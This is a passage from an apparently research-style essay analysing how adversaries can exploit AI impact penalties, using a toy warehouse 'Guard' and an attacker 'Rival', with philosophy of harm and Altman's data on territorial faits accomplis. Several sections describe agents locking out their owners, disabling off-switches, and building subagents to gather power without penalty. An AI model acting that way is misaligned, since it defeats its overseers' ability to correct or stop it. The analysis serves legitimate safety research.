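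Without the cap, the AI could earn enough reward to outweigh a large penalty. An uncapped Guard with 1,000 machines under attack would earn 1,250 points for saving them and lose 1,000 to the penalty, so it would still come out ahead if its method of defence changed 249 other things, whatever they were. It would also score higher against big raids than small ones, which gives it some reason to invite big ones. The designers of a ten-machine warehouse could set the cap at 12.5, high enough that it would never limit Guard's reward, if they know the most an attacker could put at stake.

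They could instead keep the cap and leave the saved machines out of the count. Arbital considers exempting whatever follows from completing the task, but finds that this allows too much. An AI told to paint all cars pink might use self-replicating nanomachines, and their spread would follow from the paint job as much as people noticing that their cars are pink. People would object only to the spread of the nanomachines, but the point of measuring impact was to avoid having to specify what people object to.

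Armstrong and Levinstein's narrower method compares only worlds in which the task succeeded. They remark that a deflected asteroid is a clear enough outcome for this. The AI's world is then compared with one where the asteroid missed without its help. They want such a miss to be reasonably likely, since otherwise the comparison world is itself strange. Guard would compare its block with a raid that failed for some other reason, such as a jammed door. All ten machines stay put in both worlds, so the penalty is 0 and no longer depends on the size of the raid.

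### Promising to react

Rival's other method keeps the raid at four machines, but this time Rival promises to repaint three of the remaining six if Guard blocks. The world after a block then differs from the baseline in seven machines, so blocking scores 5 − 7 = −2. A promise to repaint two machines was enough to deter a Guard that was sure Rival would do it. Adding a third machine also deters a less certain Guard, as long as it thinks the probability of repainting is above 1/3.

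Removing the cap doesn't help here, since saving four machines earns 5 points with or without it. Unlike the larger raid, which changed the world in which Guard does nothing, this promise changes the world in which Guard acts. Comparing only successful defences helps somewhat, because a jammed door wouldn't trigger the promise. The penalty is then 3, and blocking scores +2. Rival would have to promise to alter all six remaining machines, which brings the score to −1.

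Lindner and colleagues describe a natural version of this paralysis, in environments so sensitive that almost any action leads to a very different world. An agent there either does nothing or has a β so low that it allows harmful effects as well. They think sensitivity to unusual actions, such as firing an onboard weapon, matters less than sensitivity to ordinary ones, such as moving about. Rival can deliberately make the environment sensitive to the most ordinary thing Guard does. For Guard to block despite the promise about three machines, β would have to be below 5/7, or about 0.71. With a promise about all six, β would have to be below 0.5, and Guard would then tolerate more than twice as much damage for the same reward.

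### Whether to charge an agent for other people's reactions

Guard could stop counting what Rival does in response. Krakovna and Turner debated this on a forum, though they were discussing ordinary people reacting to an AI.

Krakovna thought the agent should be penalized for human reactions to its actions. Otherwise, it has an incentive to act through humans, because the effects it gets them to cause aren't penalized. An agent that is penalized for reactions will prefer actions after which people change fewer things. She considered this desirable, and the same property that stops an agent from hiding its impact in long chains of side effects. She also argued that the stepwise baseline limits the penalty, because the agent incurs it only once, when it acts, and then has no further reason to obstruct the human response.

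Turner accepted that a reasonable person would apply such a rule well, but he worried that an agent searching for the smallest penalty might find plans that restrain people as tightly as possible before it takes the action.

To see how this could happen, suppose instead that Guard's owners would respond to a blocked raid by moving three other machines to a safer building. This sensible precaution adds 3 to the penalty and lowers the score to −2, as Rival's paint did. If Guard can lock the owners out first, and the locked door counts as half a machine, then locking and blocking scores 5 − 4.5 = +0.5, so Guard locks out its owners. Arbital describes a more extreme version, in which an AI edits its programmers so that they do whatever they would have done had it stayed idle. Another participant in the forum discussions imagined an AI that cures cancer but keeps the cure secret so that people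 won't use it.

Krakovna was unsure that such plans would score best, because keeping people in stasis is also a large effect and the agent would be penalized for that too. It might learn to avoid undue influence instead. Turner replied that he didn't know how to count "stopping humans from having effects" as an effect without creating a strong incentive to offset. In the example, the result depends on how much the locked door counts. If it counts as 2 machines instead of 0.5, the plan scores −1 and Guard leaves the door alone. Designers would have to get every such number right, including for restraints they hadn't thought of, so Turner's worry seems justified. He hoped to deal with it by adding a separate check for actions that reduce the penalty without helping with the task.

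Penalizing an agent for the reactions it provokes looks worse when there is an adversary. Krakovna's rule steers an agent towards actions that provoke little response, which is reasonable if people respond because the action has affected them. But Rival responds because its response adds to Guard's penalty, so under this rule anyone who can promise a large enough reaction can stop Guard from acting.

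The restraint that Turner feared would be good security if Guard used it against Rival, for example by locking up the paint before the raid. But the formula counts three changed machines whether the owners move them or Rival paints them, so Guard has the same reason to restrain the owners as to restrain Rival.

Removing the penalty altogether brings back Krakovna's problem, since Guard could then provoke others into doing damage without being penalised. Designers could instead hold the other agent's behaviour fixed in the comparison, or ignore only threats, which requires distinguishing threats from warnings. Either way, the penalty has to depend on something besides how much changed.

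### Penalising only losses

Guard's penalty counts rescued machines as damage. An obvious fix is to penalise Guard only for machines that end up worse off than in the baseline. Blocking a raid on eight machines would then score the full 5. Blocking despite the promise to repaint three would also score 5, because repainting a machine doesn't make it worse off. Rival could still threaten real damage. Smashing three of the other machines would only bring the score down to +2, so Rival would have to threaten all six to keep Guard idle. Giving way would then at least make some sense, since blocking would lose the owners six machines to save four.

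That calculation assumes that the impact measure detects losses reliably. Relative reachability counts a state as lost if the agent can no longer reach it, or can reach it only more slowly. Krakovna and colleagues tested this on the vase that would break at the end of its conveyor belt, using the initial inaction baseline. The version that counted only losses and ignored travel time didn't penalise the rescue, because the agent could always put the vase back on the belt. When they took travel time into account, the loss-only version did penalise the rescue, and the agent put the vase back. The same happened with every version that counted gains.

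The loss-only defence therefore works best when the agent could reverse its rescue. Guard can always hand over the machines later. But nobody can bring back an asteroid that has passed, so every state that could only have followed the impact is now unreachable and counts as a loss. Rival can also exploit this by promising to engrave a tiny mark on each of the three machines instead of repainting them. No one would mind the marks, but they would be permanent, so every state with an unmarked machine would become unreachable. Loss-only reachability, with travel time ignored, thus defeats the larger raid and the promise to repaint, but may not defeat the promise to engrave.

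The score also depends on whose losses count. If the measure covered everyone's options, blocking would score −3 again, because Rival would have eight fewer machines after a failed raid than after a successful one.

More seriously, a penalty on losses does nothing to limit the agent's own power. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the forum post in which Turner introduced attainable utility, divides consequential actions into those that use up the agent's options, such as turning the planet into paperclips, and those that enlarge them, such as acquiring resources or widely useful abilities. A penalty on losses applies only to the first kind. A loss-only Guard could take over Rival's computers, the building's network and the neighbours' cameras without penalty, as long as its own options did not shrink.

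A loss-only penalty also leaves an agent free to avoid shutdown, as Krakovna and colleagues showed in their off-switch tests. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* reports that their results were consistent with predictions made before the experiments. Turner and colleagues compared the full penalty with a loss-only version in five gridworlds. In four of them, agents with either penalty avoided the side effect being tested, which was trapping a crate, bumping into a human, undoing a rescue or interfering with a pallet on its way to someone. In the fifth, only the loss-only agent disabled its off-switch. These are toy worlds, but two research groups found the same failure, and its cause doesn't depend on the worlds being small.

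Yet counting gains creates a new opening for Rival. *Towards a New Impact Measure* proves that, with a strict enough penalty, an agent will not resist being disabled, and notes that the result covers anything in the environment that might disable it, not only a designated off-switch. The post presents this as a benefit, but Rival can exploit it with a raid that would also cut Guard's power. In the baseline, Guard is off and can achieve nothing. If Guard blocks the raid, it stays on with all its abilities, and attainable utility registers the same gain as if Guard had disabled its own off-switch, which was 250 points in the earlier example. Rival can therefore make the penalty for blocking almost any raid too high by also targeting Guard's power cable.

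A loss-only Guard would defend the cable against both Rival and its owners. The two penalties fail in opposite ways because the size and direction of the change are the same whoever pulls the plug. Although a Guard that gives in to everyone would protect the cable poorly, that seems the safer failure for a very powerful AI.

### When doing nothing is the dangerous choice

Both of Rival's methods rely on Guard having an alternative that carries no impact penalty, the no-op. Lindner and colleagues argue that a baseline should represent a safe policy, under which the system harms neither its surroundings nor itself. The no-op meets that standard for a cleaning robot, but not for the driving agents described earlier.

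*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) suggests that the stepwise baseline may predispose agents to inaction when safety requires them to act. For example, a driving agent might conclude that taking its hands off the wheel is the least disruptive option.

Wainwright and Eckersley's own benchmark, SafeLife, contains a countermeasure of this kind. SafeLife is a gridworld in which living cells spread and die by the rules of Conway's Game of Life, a simple simulation where each cell's survival depends on its neighbours. Some levels contain a spawner, which keeps producing new cells at random and can disrupt the rest of the board. The best play is to fence it in with crates before doing anything else. To score side effects, Wainwright and Eckersley compare the density of cells on the board with the density in runs where the agent did nothing, and surplus cells count as much as missing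 ones. So if the crates save a pattern that the spawner would have overrun, the surviving cells increase the agent's side-effect score. Wainwright and Eckersley offer the measure only as a heuristic for testing, and call the choice of baseline for training an unsolved problem.

Designers could replace the no-op with an active policy known to be safe. Krakovna and colleagues suggest following the road as the default for a car on a winding road, but say such a default is hard to define independently of the task. Lindner and colleagues say that experts could write one for a particular system, though this takes time and isn't always feasible. They consider it a problem to solve before anyone uses impact penalties for continuous control. Krakovna acknowledged in her AXRP (2021) interview that even the no-op is clear only in toy environments, and that it isn't obvious what doing nothing means in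 the real world.

Guard's natural default is to block raids, so the baseline is the world in which it blocks. Blocking then has no penalty and scores 5, whether Rival raids four machines or eight. Rival's promise to repaint three machines after a block no longer deters Guard, because the repainting also happens in the baseline and so adds no penalty. Standing aside now departs from the baseline, and it scores −8 if Rival takes eight machines, or −7 if Rival takes four and would have repainted three after a block.

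This handles both of Rival's methods, but only for attacks the designers anticipated. If Rival finds a way in that the default policy doesn't cover, stopping it again departs from the baseline. Guard would also lose points for obeying an order from its owners to stand down during a raid. Any damage the routine block causes would carry no penalty, because it is part of the baseline.

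## Making harmful acts count as no impact because they would have happened anyway

Damage already in the baseline adds nothing to Guard's penalty, no matter who would have caused it. Rival can use this to get Guard to do harm.

Suppose Guard has an errand worth 2 points, and running it would wipe three of the ten machines. On its own, the errand scores 2 − 3 = −1, so Guard stays idle, as its designers intended. Rival wants those machines wiped but doesn't want to be caught doing it, so it promises to wipe the same three if Guard stays idle. The machines will now be wiped whether or not Guard runs the errand, so the penalty falls to 0 and the errand scores +2. Guard runs it and wipes the machines, and the logs will show no action by Rival.

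The errand still scores +1 if Rival promises to wipe only two of the three, because the penalty is then 1. The errand can also be worth running when Guard is unsure whether Rival would wipe all three. If Guard thinks the probability of this is p, its expected penalty is 3(1 − p), so the errand is worth running whenever p is above 1/3.

Rival can also make Guard prefer a more destructive action by saying it will wipe all ten machines if Guard stays idle. An errand that wipes three machines then spares seven that would have been lost in the baseline. The penalty counts those seven as impact, so the errand scores 2 − 7 = −5. A version of the errand that wipes all ten matches the baseline and scores +2, so Guard prefers it. A loss-only penalty removes that preference, but Guard still wipes the three, because they would have been wiped in the baseline too.

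The starting-state baseline would still count the three wiped machines as impact, but it would again give the AI an incentive to prevent changes it didn't cause. The stepwise baseline would not account for a promise to wipe the machines tomorrow unless it were combined with inaction rollouts, which project what would happen later if the AI did nothing.

### Two AIs that excuse each other

Harmful acts can also count as no impact when there is no adversary. Arbital calls this the problem of the backup AGI (artificial general intelligence) and credits Armstrong with noticing it. Two AIs share a task, and if one fails, the other takes over all the work. Each reasons that if it did nothing, the other would do almost the same things in its place. Each therefore rates its own impact as close to zero, even though their combined impact may be very large.

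Suppose a second Guard takes Rival's place, both Guards choose simultaneously, and each earns 2 points for running the errand. If each expects the other to run it, the three machines are lost either way, so both run it for +2. If each expects the other to stay idle, running the errand scores −1, so neither runs it. The penalty doesn't determine which of these happens, as with the line of replacement Guards.

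The excuse is weaker if the second Guard acts only after the first has visibly failed. The second Guard then has no backup of its own, so it would face the full penalty for acting and stays idle. If the first Guard foresees this, it has no excuse either. The backup therefore has to be someone or something willing to act alone, such as a person or an AI with no impact penalty.

An AI might also build its own backup. In Arbital's example, it does so in the first round of work, and the two then carry out the same steps the AI would have taken alone, so the backup adds no extra impact. In the second round, neither one's actions count as impact, because the other would have taken them anyway. Designers could penalise the AI in the first round for the backup's effect on later penalties. But an AI that plans to reduce its impact across rounds might also start regulating the weather so that its later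 actions disturb the weather less, or steer its programmers towards less impactful tasks.

If the baseline is the world in which the AI was never switched on, the agent that would have done the harm anyway may be whatever AI its owners switch on next. One forum critic of Armstrong and Levinstein's proposal considered a series of AIs, switched on one after another, that would each destroy the world. None would make much difference, because the next would have done the same. Waiting three months before starting the replacement wouldn't help if both AIs set their damage to happen in the fourth month.

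### Splitting a task on purpose

Armstrong and Levinstein tried to use this. A single low-impact AI won't aim the asteroid laser, so they split the job between two. Alice works out the x-coordinate and Bob the y-coordinate. Their designers make Alice evaluate her actions only in worlds where Bob is off, and Bob evaluate his only in worlds where Alice is off. With Bob off, the laser will miss whatever Alice does, so supplying the correct x-coordinate has low impact and Alice supplies it. Bob supplies the y-coordinate for the same reason, and the laser hits. Escaping and taking over the world would have a large impact even with Bob off, so the penalty still deters Alice from doing that.

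Each backup AI assumes that the other will do the job anyway, which makes its own contribution look negligible. Alice's and Bob's contributions also look negligible, but for a different reason. Each assumes that the other won't provide a coordinate, and one coordinate has no effect on its own.

The scheme is fragile. Armstrong's first account of it, *High impact from low impact*, warned that one AI could create a subagent that behaves well if the other AI is off and dangerously if it is on. Armstrong and Levinstein give the example of a concept under which nothing happens if the other AI is off, but a nuclear war starts if it is on. This counts as low impact because the AI was told to assume the other is off. They wanted to exclude such artificial conditions but found no easy way to tell them from natural ones. *High impact from low impact continued* treats it as a critical flaw that correct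 coordinates are only one way to satisfy the condition. It suggests that a robot is probably safe if it is safe with the other AI off and its programming doesn't refer to that AI, even implicitly. If Alice and Bob are robots that can see each other, each has to explain away the evidence that the other is on, and their behaviour becomes undefined.

A reader of Armstrong's first account noticed that this setup also lets the AI cause some harm without penalty. An AI that assumes the laser will miss also assumes that the asteroid will hit, so it isn't penalized for damage that would only occur after the asteroid hits. It could pay for more computers with a Ponzi scheme, as long as it sold only to people who wouldn't want their money back before then.

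Armstrong and Levinstein also worried that many low-impact AIs could together have a large impact that no single AI causes. Their remedy is to make each AI indifferent to the existence and outputs of the others. This works for the two Guards, because each calculates as if the other were off. Each finds that no one else would wipe the machines and that the errand would score −1, so both stay idle. But Armstrong and Levinstein call the remedy a patch for one problem and say they have no proof that there are no others.

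The patch fails against an adversary outside the designers' control. Designers can give each of their own AIs a switch with a tiny chance of failing, and have the others consider only the worlds in which it fails. But they have no such switch in Rival and may not know that Rival exists. If they do know, and have Guard consider only worlds without Rival, Rival's promise to wipe three machines no longer works. However, Guard then also earns nothing for blocking a real raid, because in a world without Rival there is nothing to save.

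Rival can also take Bob's place in the laser scheme. Suppose that wiping the machines takes two keys. Rival turns one and arranges for Guard's errand to turn the other. In a world without Rival, turning Guard's key does nothing, so the errand carries no penalty and scores +2. Making Guard ignore Rival therefore doesn't prevent the manipulation, because Rival can use a different trick.

Armstrong's *Indifference multiple changes multiple agents* later treated indifference for several agents more formally. Designers make an agent indifferent to a change by adjusting its reward to be the same whether or not the change happens. One reader replied that this requires counterfactuals about how the other agent reasons, and that it was unclear how a system could work with those. This is hard even when the AIs have the same designers, and harder with an opponent that has good reason to hide its reasoning.

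### Letting a second actor do the work

Armstrong also considered a second actor that the impact-limited agent builds itself, rather than one that is in the world from the start. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* shows that under the plain stepwise baseline, the agent can build a subagent that pursues the same task reward and then take the no-op forever. The agent's latest action is then always the no-op, so the actual world and the baseline are identical. Both include whatever the subagent does, so no deviation measure can detect a difference.

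The initial inaction baseline is harder to get around, because an agent that had done nothing since the start would never have built the subagent. If the measure is based on the state of the world, as in "twenty billion questions", the subagent's effects count just as the agent's own would. Measures based on the agent's options are easier to get around. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* uses a gridworld in which the agent earns its reward at a blue button and loses points if it becomes better able to reach a red one. The short corridor to the blue button passes close to the red one, so the agent has to go the long way round. A subagent can take the short corridor while the agent itself stays far from the red button and no better able to reach it, so the agent loses no points.

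This works only if the agent can't command the subagent. If it could order the subagent to press the red button, the subagent's position would add to the agent's power and the penalty would apply. The subagent is still somewhat constrained, because actually pressing the red button would usually raise the penalty. A limit on what the agent could do therefore becomes a weaker limit on what the agent and subagent actually do. In Armstrong's most extreme design, the agent is sealed inside a subagent that has promised to obey it in circumstances that will never arise. The promise keeps the agent's measured abilities at the right level while the subagent gathers power.

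His summary, in the terms used here, answers the question of whether a subagent neutralises the penalty:

| What the measure penalises | Stepwise inaction baseline | Initial inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in the state of the world | Yes | No |
| Losses in the agent's own options | Yes | No |
| Gains in the agent's own options | Yes | Mostly |

Armstrong thinks that, under the initial inaction baseline, subagents undermine attainable utility more than relative reachability, because attainable utility was meant to limit the agent's power. Relative reachability was meant to keep options open, and a subagent doesn't help the agent destroy options undetected.

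Krakovna objected to the middle column. She argued that a stepwise baseline without rollouts misses every delayed effect, so we should expect it to miss a subagent. With rollouts, the forecast made when the agent builds the subagent includes the subagent's later actions. Designers could also choose auxiliary goals that any subagent would inevitably affect, such as reaching any state other than the one before the subagent's creation. This wouldn't require them to define a subagent, which Armstrong thought was impossible.

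Armstrong replied that penalizing the agent for building the subagent isn't enough. The penalty has to exceed that of any other useful plan, because an agent that is penalized once and never again may still prefer to build it. Krakovna accepted that the comparison matters, and added that a subagent could also spare the agent the repeated penalties that rollouts impose on a winding road. But Armstrong's later account agrees with much of her main point. If the rollouts assume the agent does nothing, and it really does do nothing, the subagent can't tell the forecast from reality and has to behave well in both. Once the agent builds the subagent, the entries in the right column replace the "Yes" entries in the middle column.

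An independent actor can replace the subagent, and in some ways this is easier. Nobody has to build the actor, it is already outside the agent's control, and it only has to be willing to do one job, not share all the agent's goals. Suppose Guard earns its 2 points whoever runs the errand, and can leave a door unlocked so that Rival runs it and wipes the three machines on the way. Without rollouts, Guard gets almost no penalty for leaving the door unlocked, because everything Rival does afterwards happens in both of the worlds being compared. With rollouts, Guard loses 3 points for leaving it unlocked. But if Rival has promised to break in and wipe the machines if the door is locked, that penalty disappears too.

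The initial inaction baseline protects Guard's owners against subagents because Guard would never have built one in the world where it did nothing. It does not protect them here, because Rival exists in that world with all its plans and promises.

### The backup assassin

Moral philosophers call Guard's excuse the preemption problem. It arises for the counterfactual comparative account of harm, which Hanna (2015) defends in *Harm*. On this account, an event harms someone overall if and only if they would have been better off, on the whole, had it not occurred. The account resembles an impact penalty with an inaction baseline, except that it measures only how well the person's life goes.

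*Plural harm* (Carlson, Johansson and Risberg, 2023) describes an assassin with a backup. X shoots Z dead, but Y would have killed Z if X hadn't fired. Z would have been no better off without X's shot, so on the counterfactual account the shot didn't harm Z, which is very hard to believe. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a military drone that bombs a refugee camp misidentified as a rebel base. The refugees would have died anyway because the rebels were about to kill them all, yet it seems clear that the drone harmed them.

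One reply, by Daniel Immerman, is to compare what the agent did with doing nothing. This helps in a case that Carlson and colleagues discuss, in which a man chokes a philosopher but, without anger-management training, would have dismembered him. If the man had done nothing, the philosopher would have been fine. Johansson and Risberg, in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*, argue that Immerman's account fails when an agent does several things at once. It also doesn't help with the backup assassin, because Z still dies if X does nothing. An impact penalty with an inaction baseline already makes this comparison, which Rival exploits.

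Another reply is that several events can harm someone together even if none of them does so alone. In a simple version, a group of events harms a person if the person would have been better off had none of them occurred, and no smaller group within it passes the same test. The second condition excludes irrelevant events, such as a blackbird singing nearby. The two assassins' acts then harm Z as a pair. Carlson and colleagues object that the simple version gives this result even if Y only shot a corpse. They also object that if two injections are harmless separately but deadly in combination, the simple version implies that each injection harms the victim but the pair does not.

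This reply gives an awkward result in Guard's case. If Rival had never made its promise, Guard would have stayed idle and the machines would have survived. The promise passes the test by itself, so the errand drops out of the group, as the blackbird does. That may be fair to Rival, but the designers control only Guard's reward, which still gives Guard no reason to leave the machines alone.

Beckers and colleagues reject the simple comparison. They test for causation by considering what would have happened without the act while keeping some other facts as they actually were. The rebels didn't attack the camp, because the drone bombed it first. If that fact is kept fixed, the refugees would have lived without the bombing, so the bombing caused their deaths. The bombing counts as harm if it brought the refugees' utility below a default level. For Guard, the fact to keep fixed is that Rival wiped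 nothing. Without the errand, all the machines would then be intact, so the penalty is 3 again.

This seems the most useful reply for a designer, though someone has to choose the default. Beckers and colleagues expect people to disagree about the default, for example over whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending their life, and count this flexibility as an advantage. Other accounts leave designers with similar choices. *What it means for an event to harm* combines causation with a historical baseline, much like the starting-state baseline. *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* still compares counterfactuals but gives priority to the alternatives relevant to the question a situation raises, so Guard's designers would have to specify those alternatives in advance.

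### If I don't, someone else will

People also use this reasoning to judge good deeds. EA Forum's *Replaceability* gives Benjamin Todd's example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. Someone else would probably have taken the job, so the surgeon's true impact is less than 100 lives saved. MacAskill (2014) argues that every moral theory should give some weight to making a difference, and that this is often the dominant consideration in choosing a career.

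Guard's formula discounts only harm in this way, since Guard gets the full 2 points for the errand even if Rival would have run it just as well. *Replaceable Lawyers and Guilty Defendants* (2017) argues for nearly the opposite. On its account, if a lawyer expects an equally capable colleague to take the case, the reasons for defending a guilty client become extremely weak, while the reasons against are much less affected.

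Designers could make the formula more consistent by subtracting whatever task reward the baseline would have produced. If Rival would have run the same errand, Guard would gain 2 − 2 = 0 from running it, so it would have no reason to do so. But Rival can promise to wipe the machines without running the errand, and Guard would then gain the full 2 again.

*If not me, then who?* (2024), a psychological study of responsibility, found that people hold someone more responsible the harder that person would have been to replace. So a designer can't just refuse to consider what others would have done. It is harder to decide how closely what they would have done has to match what the AI did.

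### Requiring an exact match

In an early forum post, Turner proposed that an effect should be exempt from the penalty only if it would also have happened without the agent at the same time, in the same way and to the same objects. Under this rule, an agent that demolishes a city just before an asteroid would have destroyed it is still penalized.

The rule works well when the harm Rival promises only loosely matches the harm Guard would do. If Rival promises to wipe three machines other than the three Guard's errand would wipe, Guard's penalty does not fall. Uncertain timing lowers the expected penalty only slightly. Suppose Guard would wipe its three machines at noon and expects Rival to wipe the same three in one of the ten minutes starting at noon, each equally likely. The chance of an exact match is 1/10, so the expected penalty is 2.7 and the errand scores −0.7.

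Rival can respond by being more precise. If it narrows the window to two minutes, the chance of a match is 1/2, the expected penalty is 1.5, and the errand scores +0.5. If it names the machines, the minute and the deletion program, the penalty falls to 0. Rival has to know in time that Guard is staying idle, but it can promise to act at noon unless Guard has confirmed by 11:59 that the errand is under way. Such a detailed promise may be harder to believe, but it is no harder to keep, since Rival has to do nothing once Guard runs the errand. If the machines are servers, Rival could schedule a copy of Guard's own commands.

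The rule also penalises harmless help. Suppose the owners plan to wipe three old machines at noon before selling them, and Guard could do it at 11:55. Guard would lose the full 3 points just because the timing differs. If designers allowed an hour's difference to fix this, Rival's vague promise would work too.

Turner assumed an agent that could predict everyone perfectly. Without perfect prediction, there may be no definite answer to whether the harm would have matched exactly. Peet and Pitcovski (2022), in *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value*, argue that if physics involves chance, the standard treatment of counterfactuals leaves the value of any event indeterminate, from terribly harmful to highly beneficial. Their solution is a theory that lets us ignore untypical possibilities. LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026) summarises Adam Wingårdh's broader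 argument that in most ordinary cases of harm, it is neither true nor false that the victim would otherwise have been better off. Guard can still work with probabilities, but a standard that requires the same minute and the same machine depends on the details that are hardest to forecast. Rival's promise supplies those details, so the rule may excuse Guard more readily when an adversary has arranged the match than when the same damage really was going to happen anyway.

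## Faits accomplis and gradual encroachment

Rival has a reason to act first and leave Guard to decide whether to undo the result, because Guard can doubt even a detailed promise but not an empty rack that used to hold six machines. Acting first in this way creates a fait accompli, a change one side makes before the other can respond, so that reversing it becomes the departure from the status quo.

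In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling explains the advantage with the legal doctrine of "last clear chance", which holds responsible whichever party had the last clear chance to avoid an accident. In strategy, when both sides want to avoid a collision, the advantage often goes to the side that arranges the status quo in its favour and leaves the last clear chance to the other.

In *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence* (2018), the political scientist Dan Altman describes three ways for an armed criminal to get a rich man's wallet. He can shoot the man and take it, which is brute force. He can demand it at gunpoint, which is coercion. Or he can grab it and bet that the victim won't attack to get it back, which is a fait accompli. The thief doesn't need a credible threat to get the wallet this third way, though one helps him keep it.

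### How often states take territory this way

*Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (Altman, 2015) challenges the usual assumption among scholars of international crises that states make gains through credible threats. *By fait accompli, not coercion* (Altman, 2017) compares threats and faits accomplis as ways of gaining territory, using new data on every land grab since 1918. From 1918 to 2016, states seized territory by fait accompli 112 times, while only 13 publicly declared threats led another state to hand territory over. Altman classifies attempts to conquer entire states separately, as brute force.

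These figures count only gains, so they don't show that a grab is more likely to succeed than a threat. They also leave out threats that states made in private. But the ratio is nearly nine to one, and it would take many private threats to even it out.

According to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), a notice of his book *Taking Territory*, his data now cover 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024. Before 1945, a state attempting conquest often started a war and then tried to occupy a large territory. States now more often seize a small region and then try to avoid a war. But miscalculated faits accomplis have started many of the wars since 1945. Islands have been safer targets. Altman's 2018 slides list 36 island grabs since 1918, and only the one in the Falklands led to war.

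A state may leave lost land alone because retaking it could start a war, whereas Guard leaves lost machines alone because its formula counts their return as impact, even when retaking them is perfectly safe. Altman's data are not directly about AI, but they suggest that an opponent who can choose between seizing and threatening will often seize when the defender has reason not to reverse the loss. An impact penalty gives an AI such a reason by design.

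### What each baseline treats as the status quo

Suppose Rival takes six machines the night before Guard's owners switch it on. Retaking them would earn Guard 5 points, the maximum. But Rival already holds the six machines in all three baselines, so Guard would lose 6 points for moving them. Retaking them therefore scores 5 − 6 = −1, and Guard leaves them with Rival.

The baselines give different results if Rival acts after Guard is on. This table shows the score for retaking six machines, assuming that Guard can do so without disturbing anything else:

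| When Rival takes the machines | Starting-state baseline | Initial inaction baseline | Stepwise inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before switch-on | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| After switch-on, as it would have done anyway | +5 | −1 | −1 |
| After switch-on, only because of something Guard did | +5 | +5 | −1 |

Where the table shows +5, leaving the machines with Rival scores −6, because the loss itself departs from the baseline. A Guard with the starting-state baseline therefore has strong reasons to undo anything Rival does after switch-on, but equally strong reasons to undo harmless changes. Rival has to know the launch date to get past it.

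The initial inaction baseline includes whatever Rival would have done unopposed, so the score is the same whether Rival has already taken the six machines or has only announced a raid on them. Blocking the announced raid also scored −1. If Rival takes the machines first, it doesn't have to convince Guard that a raid is coming.

The last row covers thefts that Guard accidentally makes possible. Suppose Guard turns a camera to read a label, and Rival uses the gap in coverage to steal the machines. If Guard had done nothing since the start, the camera would still be pointed at the door and the machines would be safe. The initial inaction baseline therefore gives Guard a reason to get them back. The stepwise baseline gives it no such reason, because it restarts after the theft. With inaction rollouts, Guard would lose points for turning the camera if it foresaw the theft, but getting the machines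 back would not recover those points. Closing the front door in the earlier example was pointless for the same reason.

Designers still choose the stepwise baseline. Tong and colleagues did so partly because it never penalizes inaction. This helps Rival, because Guard can then accept any loss without penalty.

### One slice at a time

A rival can take things gradually instead of all at once. *Salami Tactics* (2021) defines salami tactics as the repeated use of limited faits accomplis to gain influence at an adversary's expense without provoking major retaliation. It traces the name to Mátyás Rákosi, the Hungarian Communist leader, who claimed in the late 1940s that he had got his rivals to cut off larger and larger parts of their own party like slices of salami.

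Schelling illustrates gradual encroachment with a child who is told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in the water, then stands up, which puts no more of him in the water than before. He wades about without going deeper, then goes a little deeper, and soon his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. Nobody can spell out a commitment in every detail, so it doesn't apply to trespasses below some level, and the trespasser can raise that level a little at a time.

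An impact penalty creates such a threshold whenever intervening has a side effect of fixed size. Suppose Guard has to close the loading bay temporarily each time it stops a theft, and the penalty for this disruption is the same as for half a machine. If Rival takes one machine a week, stopping each theft earns 1.25 points and incurs a penalty of 1.5, for a score of −0.25. Guard therefore lets each machine go, and after ten weeks Rival has all ten. If Rival had tried to take four at once, stopping it would have scored 5 − 4.5 = +0.5, and Guard would have closed the bay.

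With this disruption included, Guard stops only thefts of three or four machines. It is indifferent to a theft of two, because stopping it scores 0, and it allows a theft of five, because the cap on its reward means that stopping it scores 5 − 5.5 = −0.5. Rival can therefore succeed with a small enough theft or a large enough one under either inaction baseline. Under the starting-state baseline, stopping the theft of a single machine scores 1.25 − 0.5 = +0.75 and allowing it scores −1, so Rival can't succeed by taking machines one at a time.

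*Salami Tactics* includes a formal model in which one state decides whether to take a slice and the defender then accepts the loss or retaliates. The defender accepts when retaliating would cost more than the present and future influence it expects to save. The model predicts that the tactic is most attractive when:

- retaliation is costly for the defender;
- the defender is unlikely to reverse the change;
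- the slice is cheap to take;
- the defender has little fear of further slices;
- the attacker expects further gains.

Attackers work hard to meet the fourth condition, claiming that their aims are limited or that a patrol crossed the line by mistake. Rival doesn't need to make such claims, because when Guard evaluates each theft separately, its formula has no term for the next one. A defender that looked ahead might reason that one firm response would end the campaign. If closing the bay once also deterred three later thefts, it would save four machines and score +0.5.

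Schelling advises a defender who cannot draw an exact line to be occasionally unreasonable, because an attacker is less likely to exploit a loophole if the defender sometimes reacts when it doesn't need to. Guard could imitate this by setting β to 1 or 0.5 with equal probability before each decision. At 0.5, stopping a single theft scores 1.25 − 0.75 = +0.5, so Rival would lose about half its slices. However, the same random choice would apply to Guard's own errands. The errand that wipes three machines for 2 points scores −1 when β is 1 but +0.5 when β is 0.5, so Guard would run about half of such harmful errands.

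Altman recommends tripwires, such as a small garrison whose presence makes a wider response hard to avoid. The warehouse equivalent is a lock that closes automatically when anyone removes a machine. If the owners install it before they switch Guard on, it also works in the world where Guard does nothing, so Guard isn't penalized for its effects. If Guard installs it, the machines it is forecast to save count against Guard. This seems a better answer than the lottery, although a lock stops only the kinds of theft the owners anticipated when they bought it.

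### Paying to limit its own choices

Slicing exploits an agent that evaluates each step separately, but Armstrong also found a problem with agents that look ahead. In *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline*, posted in July 2020 in response to Krakovna's discussion of baselines, he argued that an impact penalty can make an agent disagree with its later self. He calls an agent time-inconsistent if it would give up reward now to restrict its later choices. The environment can then extract reward from the agent without giving it any advantage in return.

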